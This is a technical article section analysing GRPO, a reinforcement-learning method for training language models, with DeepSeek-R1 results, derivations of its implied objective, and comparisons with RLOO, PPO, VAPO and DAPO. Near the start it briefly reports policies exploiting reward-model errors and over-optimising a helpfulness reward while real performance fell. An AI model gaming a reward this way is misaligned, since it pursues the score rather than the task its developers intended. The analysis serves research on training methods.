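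They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found that policies exploit such models' errors during long training runs. They used automatic checks instead, but excluded mathematical proofs from the training data because proofs are hard to verify this way. A reward based on the final answer also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and every token in a response had the same advantage. The maximum response length rose from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew much longer, and words associated with checking and revision became five to seven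 times as frequent.

Guo and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.04 for DeepSeekMath, and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the policy's drift but not keep it close to the original model, which is a large departure from the RLHF objective.

Clipping was also loose. The trainer generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had changed before it was trained on the later batches. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, $\varepsilon$ was 10. Taken literally, this limits the probability ratio to between −9 and 11. The ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and the upper one applies only when a token has become more than 11 times as likely. Guo and colleagues say that lower values of $\varepsilon$ cut off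 the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher ones may make training unstable.

Their printed objective differs from DeepSeekMath's because it uses the probability ratio of the whole response and does not divide by length. Their remark about tokens suggests that the code still clipped token by token, so the formula may be a simplification.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's results with GRPO and rewards for accuracy and format, using models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero's scores show that reinforcement learning can work very well without a value function, but not that removing it helped, because the DeepSeek-R1 paper compares GRPO with PPO on a much smaller model.

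### DeepSeek-R1 and general preferences

R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues alternated supervised fine-tuning with two stages of GRPO. The first stage used checkable rewards plus a bonus for keeping to one language. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, with general prompts and reward models for helpfulness and safety added in the last 400.

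Guo and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and they kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, so that the reward model would not score answers higher just for being long. They trained the safety model on single responses labelled safe or unsafe, the kind of feedback that KTO uses directly.

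| Score | Before first GRPO stage | After | Before second GRPO stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, relies on an AI judge. The first stage mostly improved maths and programming, and the second mostly improved these two scores, so GRPO worked with both kinds of reward. The second-stage gains may overstate how much people would prefer the new answers, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format. In human voting between anonymous models on Chatbot Arena, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking in January 2025, but that result reflects the whole training process and can't be credited to the second stage.

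Training used the preference rewards for only 400 steps because longer training with them led to overoptimisation. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. A group baseline can't prevent this, because if the reward model overrates a style, responses in that style score above the group mean and GRPO makes them more likely. Guo and colleagues regard large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, as an open problem. For those tasks they relied on supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

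## What objective does GRPO's normalisation imply?

RLHF starts from an explicit objective, whereas GRPO specifies an update and leaves the objective implicit. If GRPO only subtracted the group's mean reward, it would maximise expected reward, as RLHF does. But it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has an effect that depends on the kind of reward and the size of the group.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

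Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. In a large group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

When the success rate $p$ is 0.05, a correct response has an advantage of +4.36 and an incorrect one has −0.23. At $p=0.95$, the advantages are +0.23 and −4.36. As Mroueh (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, GRPO mainly reinforces successes on hard prompts and mainly penalises failures on easy ones.

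The expected gradient reveals the objective. Leave out clipping, the KL term and the division by length for now, and write $r$ for the reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]-p\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

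The second expectation in the numerator is zero for a policy's own samples, and the first is the gradient of the success rate $p$. With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*.

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ weights a small gain in a prompt's success rate $p$. It is 2 at $p=0.5$ and 4.59 at both $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$, so an extra percentage point counts 2.3 times as much at either of those extremes as at 50%. Raising one prompt's success rate from 95% to 100% increases the objective as much as raising another's from 50% to 72%.

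Davis and Recht show that other ways of weighting the samples correspond to other functions of $p$:

| Update, with large groups | Objective for each prompt | Weight at $p=0.05$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 |
| Train on the correct responses only, averaged | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
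| Subtract the mean and divide by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21.1 | 4 | 21.1 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these to plain $p$. All four increase with $p$, so they have the same optimum for a single prompt, and also for a set of prompts if the model can learn to answer every one correctly. The choice matters when the model can't, or when training stops early, because it then affects which prompts improve most.

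The arcsine result needs large groups. For a group of any size, let $\hat p$ be the fraction of its responses that are correct. The weight is then $\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\big]$ divided by $p(1-p)$, which follows from Davis and Recht's general formula:

| Group size | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.05$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 1.69 |
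| 64 | 1.98 | 4.34 | 2.19 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4.59 | 2.29 |

Normalisation hardly reweights prompts when groups are small. When a prompt is hard, most small groups contain no correct response and give no signal, which offsets the larger advantages in the remaining groups. The arcsine therefore describes the objective well for DeepSeekMath's groups of 64, though not for its graded rewards, and less well for R1-Zero's groups of 16. The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation also has a small effect, bringing the objective closer to plain $p$ as it increases.

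### Groups of two

With two responses and unequal rewards, the mean is halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same update as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, because the advantages depend only on which reward is higher.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out the resulting objective in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. Apart from the KL term, the policy maximises

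$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)\big],$$

where $y\succ y'$ means that $y$ gets the higher reward. Without ties, this is twice the probability of winning, minus 1. IPO also maximises the untransformed probability of being preferred, but IPO's rival responses come from the dataset, while GRPO's come from the policy's own previous version. In this respect, GRPO with groups of two is closer to online IPO. For a right-or-wrong reward, the expression reduces to the new policy's success rate minus the old one's, which agrees with the constant weight in the first row of the table above.

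In groups larger than two, the advantages depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 10. In groups of two, their average advantages are −0.67, 0 and +0.67, because the middle response wins as often as it loses. In a very large group, they are −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41. The middle response's advantage is now almost as low as the worst one's, because both rewards are far below the mean. Changing the group size can therefore change what GRPO optimises, as well as how noisy the updates are.

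In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested GRPO with groups of two responses on reasoning tasks. These smaller groups retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth as many responses generated and 21% of the training time. They conclude that GRPO works mainly by contrasting good responses with bad ones and does not depend on an accurate estimate of the baseline.

The proposed explanation is that a correct and a wrong response to the same prompt have similar gradients, so subtracting one from the other cancels shared noise. If the two gradients are equally noisy and have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has only 40% of the variance of either gradient. If the correlation is below 0.5, the difference has more variance than either gradient.

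The result is also evidence about whether the arcsine objective's extra weight on hard and easy prompts matters. With right-or-wrong rewards, training with groups of 16 applies this extra weight, whereas training with groups of two maximises plain $p$. If the two perform almost equally well, the extra weight can't have mattered much in those experiments, unless its effect happened to offset that of having fewer responses.

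### What the KL term penalises

On average, GRPO's KL term has the value of the divergence that RLHF penalises, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but the gradient of the opposite one. This happens because the trainer differentiates the estimate while treating the samples as fixed, which leaves out how the policy's changes affect which responses it writes. With $c$ again standing for the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's, the expected gradient for whole responses sampled from the current policy is

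$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The KL divergence used in RLHF is large when the policy produces outputs that the reference policy rarely would, whereas swapping its arguments gives a divergence that is large when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference policy would.

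Vojnovic and Yun derive the policy at which training settles. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation and taking a large group, it satisfies

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\beta}{\beta+\bar r-r(y)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. In RLHF, a response's probability falls exponentially as its reward drops. Here it falls much more slowly. The table applies both formulas to the toy prompt from the first section, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

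| Response | Reference | RLHF's penalty, β = 1 | GRPO's penalty, β = 1 | RLHF's penalty, β = 0.1 | GRPO's penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.000000005 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.00007 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.9999 | 0.946 |

At $\beta=1$, the two policies are similar. At $\beta=0.1$, GRPO's penalty keeps the probability of A, the worst response, at 2.5% because the reference policy would produce A half the time.

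Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this penalty as training proceeds. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the division is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. As the policy settles on one answer, its rewards vary less, so the effective $\beta$ shrinks.

GRPO computes the penalty token by token, so in practice it applies to the choice of each next token, given the text the policy has already written. The equivalence also holds only on average and when the samples come from the current policy. A trainer can get the gradient of RLHF's divergence by multiplying each estimate by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. Vojnovic and Yun show that with this change, and without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO's objective has the same form as RLHF's.

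Mroueh studies the division together with RLHF's KL penalty, assuming that each round of training finds the exact optimum for the advantages computed from the previous policy. Each round then sets the log-odds of success to

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and a reference success rate of 5%, the success rate rises to 84%, falls to 44% and then 28%, and settles at about 31%. RLHF with the same $\beta$ would reach 12.5%. Mroueh proves that any success rate at which this process settles is higher than the reference policy's.

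Real training can end far from these optima. In Mroueh's experiment, GRPO with $\beta=0.1$ raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K test questions from 21% to 37.5%. According to the formula, even a question that the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time should reach a success rate above 99.99%. Some of the gap arises because the test questions were not in the training set, and Mroueh also attributes it to statistical and computational errors. The expected gradient is probably a better guide to a finite training run than the policy to which training would eventually converge.

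### Long wrong answers

Dividing by response length also introduces a bias, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Within a group, a wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 200 tokens gets, so training favours longer wrong responses. Among correct responses, it favours shorter ones.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that learning from wrong answers contributes to the growth in response length. A simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones.

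Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may cause some of the growth in reasoning models' responses during training. Researchers often treat this growth as a sign that a model is learning to check its work. It is unclear how far Liu and colleagues' argument applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since the objective printed in its paper doesn't divide by length.

PPO's usual objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every training sequence has the same length. An experiment in which responses grow longer under both PPO and GRPO therefore doesn't rule out the length bias as the cause.

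According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), commonly used packages such as Hugging Face's TRL default to DAPO's version of the GRPO loss instead of the original. DAPO's version sums the loss over all tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens, so tokens with the same advantage in the same group have equal weight, whichever response they are in.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues call the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. They also omit the KL term, on the grounds that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. The objective becomes

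$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big)\right], \qquad \tilde A_i = r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

$L$ is a constant, such as the maximum response length, so it only rescales the learning rate.

$\tilde A_i$ equals $1-1/G$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean of the *other* rewards, so including the response's own reward in the group mean only changes the scale. The other responses don't depend on response $i$, so their mean is a valid baseline. Before clipping, the expected gradient for a right-or-wrong reward is exactly $(1-1/G)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$, up to the constant $L$.

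Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset and testing it on five maths benchmarks. Responses initially grew longer under both methods. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had started to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. Accuracy was similar. The difference in length also appeared with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

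These results support the argument about length bias. They provide less evidence about difficulty bias, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once and removing the length division alone should shorten wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which then scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for a model of its size in March 2025. That score is 13 of 30 questions, and without a matching GRPO run it doesn't show which algorithm is better.

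*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions, in three tests. Each score is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over values of $k$ from 1 to 256. Dr. GRPO scored 89.3 against GRPO's 88.8, 28.5 against 27.7, and 83.4 against 79.2. Removing the divisions didn't lower the score in any test, but the gain was less than one point in two of them.

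### The case for keeping the standard deviation

The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it helps the policy learn hard prompts faster. Suppose each prompt has its own adjustable log-odds of a correct answer, and let $p$ be the corresponding probability. The gradient of $p$ with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, so without the division each step is proportional to the variance of the reward. With the division, in large groups, it is proportional to the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also relates the differences between these methods to the group's standard deviation.

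Without division by the standard deviation, the step at $p=0.05$ is 19% as large as at $p=0.5$. With the division, it is 44% as large, so GRPO still moves hard prompts less than medium ones. If both methods have the same step size at $p=0.5$, raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 50% takes about 2.7 times as many steps without the division. The division, which Liu and colleagues call a bias, partly corrects for the weak gradients on hard prompts.

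But the signal on hard prompts is also noisier. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that when successes are rare, the update depends on very few examples, often only one. At $p=0.05$ with groups of 16, about two-thirds of the groups with any success have exactly one. That single correct response gets an advantage of 3.87, even if it reached the right answer by luck.

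Reward models score responses on arbitrary scales, and dividing by the standard deviation also makes the update independent of the scale. Anyone who drops the division has to choose the learning rate to suit the reward model.

The strongest evidence against the division comes from tasks with uncertain outcomes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict probabilities. GRPO made the models extremely overconfident, while PPO, GRPO without the division and a leave-one-out method produced well-calibrated predictions.

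A small example shows how this can happen. An event has an 80% chance of occurring, and two responses predict 75% and 85%. The reward is minus the squared error. If the event occurs, the higher prediction scores better by 0.04, and if it doesn't, the lower one scores better by 0.16. On average, these differences cancel:

$$0.8\times0.04-0.2\times0.16=0.$$

Training on the raw rewards therefore correctly favours neither 75% nor 85%. After GRPO's division, the better prediction gets +1 and the worse one −1, whichever outcome occurs. The higher prediction scores better 80% of the time, so GRPO favours it, and the same effect pushes later predictions towards 100%.

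This difficulty arises with human preferences, because people often disagree about which response is better, but not with maths problems that have a known answer, where a given response always gets the same reward. For maths and code, dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much training effort goes to hard and easy prompts. When outcomes are uncertain, it can change which answer is best under the objective.

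### Are all these methods special cases of one objective?

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, claim that DPO, IPO, KTO, GRPO and two other methods are all special cases of ΨPO. They define ΨPO differently from Azar and colleagues, who apply Ψ to the probability that one response is preferred to another. In the survey, Ψ is a convex function of DPO's scaled margin, and the objective is to minimise

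$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\Psi(\beta h)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a fixed dataset of preference pairs. This is essentially the family of losses that Tang and colleagues studied in 2024.

The reduction is exact for DPO, IPO and SLiC, apart from the scale of IPO's β. The survey's theorem lists only these three cases, and it gives no derivation for KTO or GRPO.

KTO doesn't fit because its loss depends on more than the margin between the two responses. If one policy has log-ratios of +2.5 for the good response and −2.5 for the bad one, and another has −20 and −25, both have a margin of 5. But with $\beta=0.1$, both weights at 1 and the reference point at zero, KTO's total loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 0.96 for the second. KTO and DPO are both human-aware losses, but losses in that class share only a general form and can differ in their value function and reference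 point.

GRPO doesn't fit the survey's definition either, because it has no fixed dataset of pairs. It is closer to the original ΨPO, which compares a response sampled from the policy with one sampled from a distribution μ. With groups of two, GRPO's reward term matches ΨPO with the identity function if μ is the previous policy and ties count as half a win. A full match also requires removing clipping and the division by length, and correcting the gradient of the KL term. Even then, μ changes whenever the policy does, so the target of training is an equilibrium of self-play rather than the maximum of a fixed objective.

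No choice of Ψ works for large groups. Consider a right-or-wrong reward with μ equal to the policy. A correct response faces a wrong rival with probability $1-p$ and ties with a correct one with probability $p$. In ΨPO, the gap between the value of a correct response and that of a wrong one is therefore

$$(1-p)\big[\Psi(1)-\Psi(\tfrac12)\big]+p\,\big[\Psi(\tfrac12)-\Psi(0)\big].$$

For any Ψ with finite values, this gap is linear in $p$. GRPO's gap is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A Ψ with infinite values, such as the log-odds, makes the gap infinite at every $p$ between 0 and 1.

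Wu and colleagues make a narrower claim, that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states it as a theorem about right-or-wrong rewards, for whole responses and without clipping. If $m$ of a group's $G$ responses are correct and $n$ are wrong, GRPO's gradient is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong responses. DPO's gradient is also a positive weight times a good response's gradient minus a bad one's.

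The algebra is correct, but it shows only that both methods raise the probability of good responses relative to bad ones. The weights determine where training stops. DPO's weight falls as the policy's margin over the reference grows, so conflicting labels can balance at a finite margin. GRPO's weight depends on how many responses in the group were correct. Without a KL term, its updates continue until the policy always succeeds or always fails.

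The theorem also doesn't account for where the responses come from. DPO trains on the same pairs throughout, whereas GRPO samples new responses from the current policy, so the two methods would average their gradients over different responses even if their weights were equal. Chen and colleagues analyse how DPO's optimum depends on the distribution that supplied the responses, and find that this optimum generally has no closed form. When preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, two developers who use the same loss and ask the same people can end up with different optimal policies because they sampled different responses.

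## Does GRPO do as well as training with a value function?

With an accurate value function, a developer can assign credit to individual steps and needs only one response per prompt. GRPO gives up both advantages to avoid relying on a second network's predictions. Which method does better therefore depends on how well a developer can train the value function, and published comparisons have produced conflicting results.

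For the same number of responses, GRPO covers fewer prompts than PPO can, because it samples a group of responses to each prompt. If each round generates 8,192 responses, PPO can spread them over 8,192 prompts, while GRPO with groups of 16 covers only 512.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that RLHF needs neither a value function nor most of PPO's other parts. They return to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992 that multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline. Their preferred version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples $G$ responses to a prompt and gives each one the average reward of the *others* as its baseline:

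$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

If $\bar r$ is the mean of the whole group, the other rewards add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, so

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

RLOO's advantage is therefore the mean-subtracted reward times $G/(G-1)$. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, while RLOO gives 1 and −0.33. The factor of 4/3 is the same for every response and prompt, so it acts like a change in the learning rate.

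Dr. GRPO uses the same advantage without this factor, so the two methods are very close. RLOO has no clipping, and it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and HH-RLHF conversations. GPT-4 compared each model's output with an answer from the dataset, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
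|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value function | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Value function, with λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | The other three responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The vanilla policy gradient still has a value function. Unlike PPO, it sets λ to 1, so that each token's advantage is the reward that followed minus the predicted value. It also drops clipping, which made little difference by itself. Together, these changes added 20 points on Llama. Replacing the value function with a running average then added 3 points at most. In these experiments, PPO did worse mainly because it used the value function's predictions in place of some of the actual reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues tried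 λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward rose with each increase.

They argue that this is because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes its gradients less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random weights. A value function would therefore remove noise that did little harm, while adding errors of its own.

PPO's score on Llama may be due more to that run than to the method. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 61 for RLOO with four responses per prompt, and better tuning might have closed much of the gap. Part of RLOO's gain may also come from the extra data in its additional responses, which take more time to generate. But with Pythia on the HH data, two responses per prompt beat four.

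### The same model and the same number of responses

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes a small comparison of PPO and GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After 250 training steps with Qwen-2.5-3B, PPO reached a reward of 0.567 and GRPO 0.575. With only one score for each method, a difference that small could easily be chance.

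*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares the two methods more carefully. It starts GRPO and PPO from the same policy, gives them the same policy objective and the same number of responses per batch, and repeats the comparison at different batch sizes. The tasks range from control problems and short maths questions to long jobs that agents carry out in a computer terminal. In some settings GRPO overtakes PPO once the batch is large enough. In others the two tie, or PPO still leads at the largest batch tested.

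Batch size may matter because a value function retains what it learned from earlier batches, which helps most when each new batch is small. A group average uses only the current group's responses, so it never goes out of date, and its error shrinks as the group grows. Comparing the methods at the same number of responses also ignores the extra compute and memory that PPO needs for its value function.

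The PPO in that study is a stronger baseline than the one Ahmadian and colleagues used. It includes two corrections from *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance paper that makes the strongest case for bringing back the value function.

### What VAPO changed

The VAPO team trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on maths and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. With ordinary PPO, the model scored 5%, and its responses shrank until it answered without any reasoning.

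The team blames how the value function is initialised. Developers often start it from a reward model, which, as *GRPO-λ* (2025) also notes, doesn't predict the policy's expected reward. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the value function starts out with wrong predictions for most tokens. With λ at the usual 0.95, it then learns mostly from those predictions.

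VAPO has three remedies:

- **Pretraining the value function.** The trainer holds the policy fixed, samples responses and fits the value function to their actual rewards. Policy training starts only after 50 steps of this.
- **Separate values of λ.** The value function learns with λ = 1, so its targets are actual rewards. The policy's advantages use a lower λ.
- **A λ that depends on length.** For a response of $l$ tokens, the policy uses $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$.

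The formula gives $\lambda = 0.95$ for a 400-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 5% of the response's length, so a token's advantage depends mostly on changes in value over the next 20 tokens in the shorter response and the next 500 in the longer one. At either length, the final reward's direct weight at the first token is only about $e^{-20}$. The advantages of early tokens in VAPO therefore depend almost entirely on the value function, and the method works only if the value function's predictions are good.

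The researchers removed VAPO's changes one at a time:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the value function | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping bound | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
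| VAPO without groups | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B) | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |

VAPO scored 60% or 61% on AIME in each of three runs, ten points above DAPO, the best method without a value function in the comparison. But VAPO also adds a loss that trains the model directly to imitate correct responses, and without that loss it scores 54%. The remaining four-point lead is about one of AIME's 30 problems. According to the abstract, the experimental settings were identical, but the scores for GRPO and DAPO come from earlier reports rather than new runs. VAPO also reached DAPO's score in 60% as many updates, although that count leaves out the computation needed to train the value function.

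The ablations are better evidence about how a value function fails. Training with a poorly initialised value function scores 11%, against 47% for GRPO, which uses none. Training with the wrong λ also scores below GRPO. According to the VAPO paper, Open-Reasoner-Zero, another PPO variant, uses actual returns instead of GAE and only matches GRPO and DAPO. That fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that λ = 1 fixes much of what is wrong with PPO.

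Sampling a group of responses to each prompt improved VAPO even though it has a value function. With 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, VAPO scored 5 points higher than it did without groups. The VAPO paper attributes the gain to the contrast between good and bad responses to the same prompt, which suggests that groups are useful for more than estimating a baseline.

*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions, on theoretical grounds, whether a value function can be accurate enough for long symbolic reasoning and whether VAPO's gains would extend to unfamiliar problems. VAPO's main results all come from one model and one benchmark, so they aren't enough to resolve either question.

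### DAPO's clipping bounds and filter

Other researchers kept GRPO's group average but changed other parts of the method. DAPO gives every token equal weight, adjusts the reward for overlong responses and drops the KL term. It also changes how the trainer clips updates and which groups it uses.

The clipping change addresses *entropy collapse*, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training and stops trying alternatives. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that PPO often includes a bonus for varied outputs, while GRPO doesn't.

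Clipping can speed up the collapse because it limits relative changes. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing up a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the upper ε to 0.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.2, since a larger lower ε would let training push rare tokens towards zero. The difference compounds, so over ten rounds at the limit, a token's probability could grow about 12-fold instead of 6-fold.

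DAPO's filter removes groups in which the responses are all correct or all incorrect. With all its changes, DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for GRPO, and used half as many updates.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tests several of these changes separately. It trains Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard maths problems, starting from both base models and "aligned" versions that had already been trained further. No run used a learned value function, so the results bear on how to improve GRPO, not on whether to choose it over PPO.

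| Change | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping bound | Little effect on entropy, and sometimes lower accuracy | Slower loss of entropy and higher accuracy |
| Equal weight for every token | Higher accuracy, especially on hard problems | Usually worse than averaging within each response |

The best upper clipping bound also varied. It was 0.32 for the aligned 4B model and 0.28 for the 8B one. At a bound of 0.2, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often open a new line of reasoning. At 0.28, it mostly affected common words and punctuation.

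The result for base models seems to contradict VAPO, where removing the higher bound lowered a base model's score by 14 points. The number of updates per round may explain this. Liu, Liu and colleagues used batches as large as a whole round of responses, so the policy changed little between generating a response and being trained on it, and clipping affected only about 0.3% of the base models' updates. VAPO collected 8,192 responses at a time and used mini-batches of 512. If that means 512 responses, the policy changed up to 15 times before it was trained on the last of them, and the bound would have mattered much more. The models also differ in size, so this explanation is a guess.

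The results also depend on the setting. Ignoring responses that ran past the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000. Training improved the aligned models by only about 2 percentage points overall, which left little room to show that any change helped them.

Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined the two changes that had worked best for base models and called the result Lite PPO, although it has no value function. It subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation of the whole *batch* and gives every token equal weight. On their accuracy curves, Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO, which on the smaller model peaked and then collapsed.

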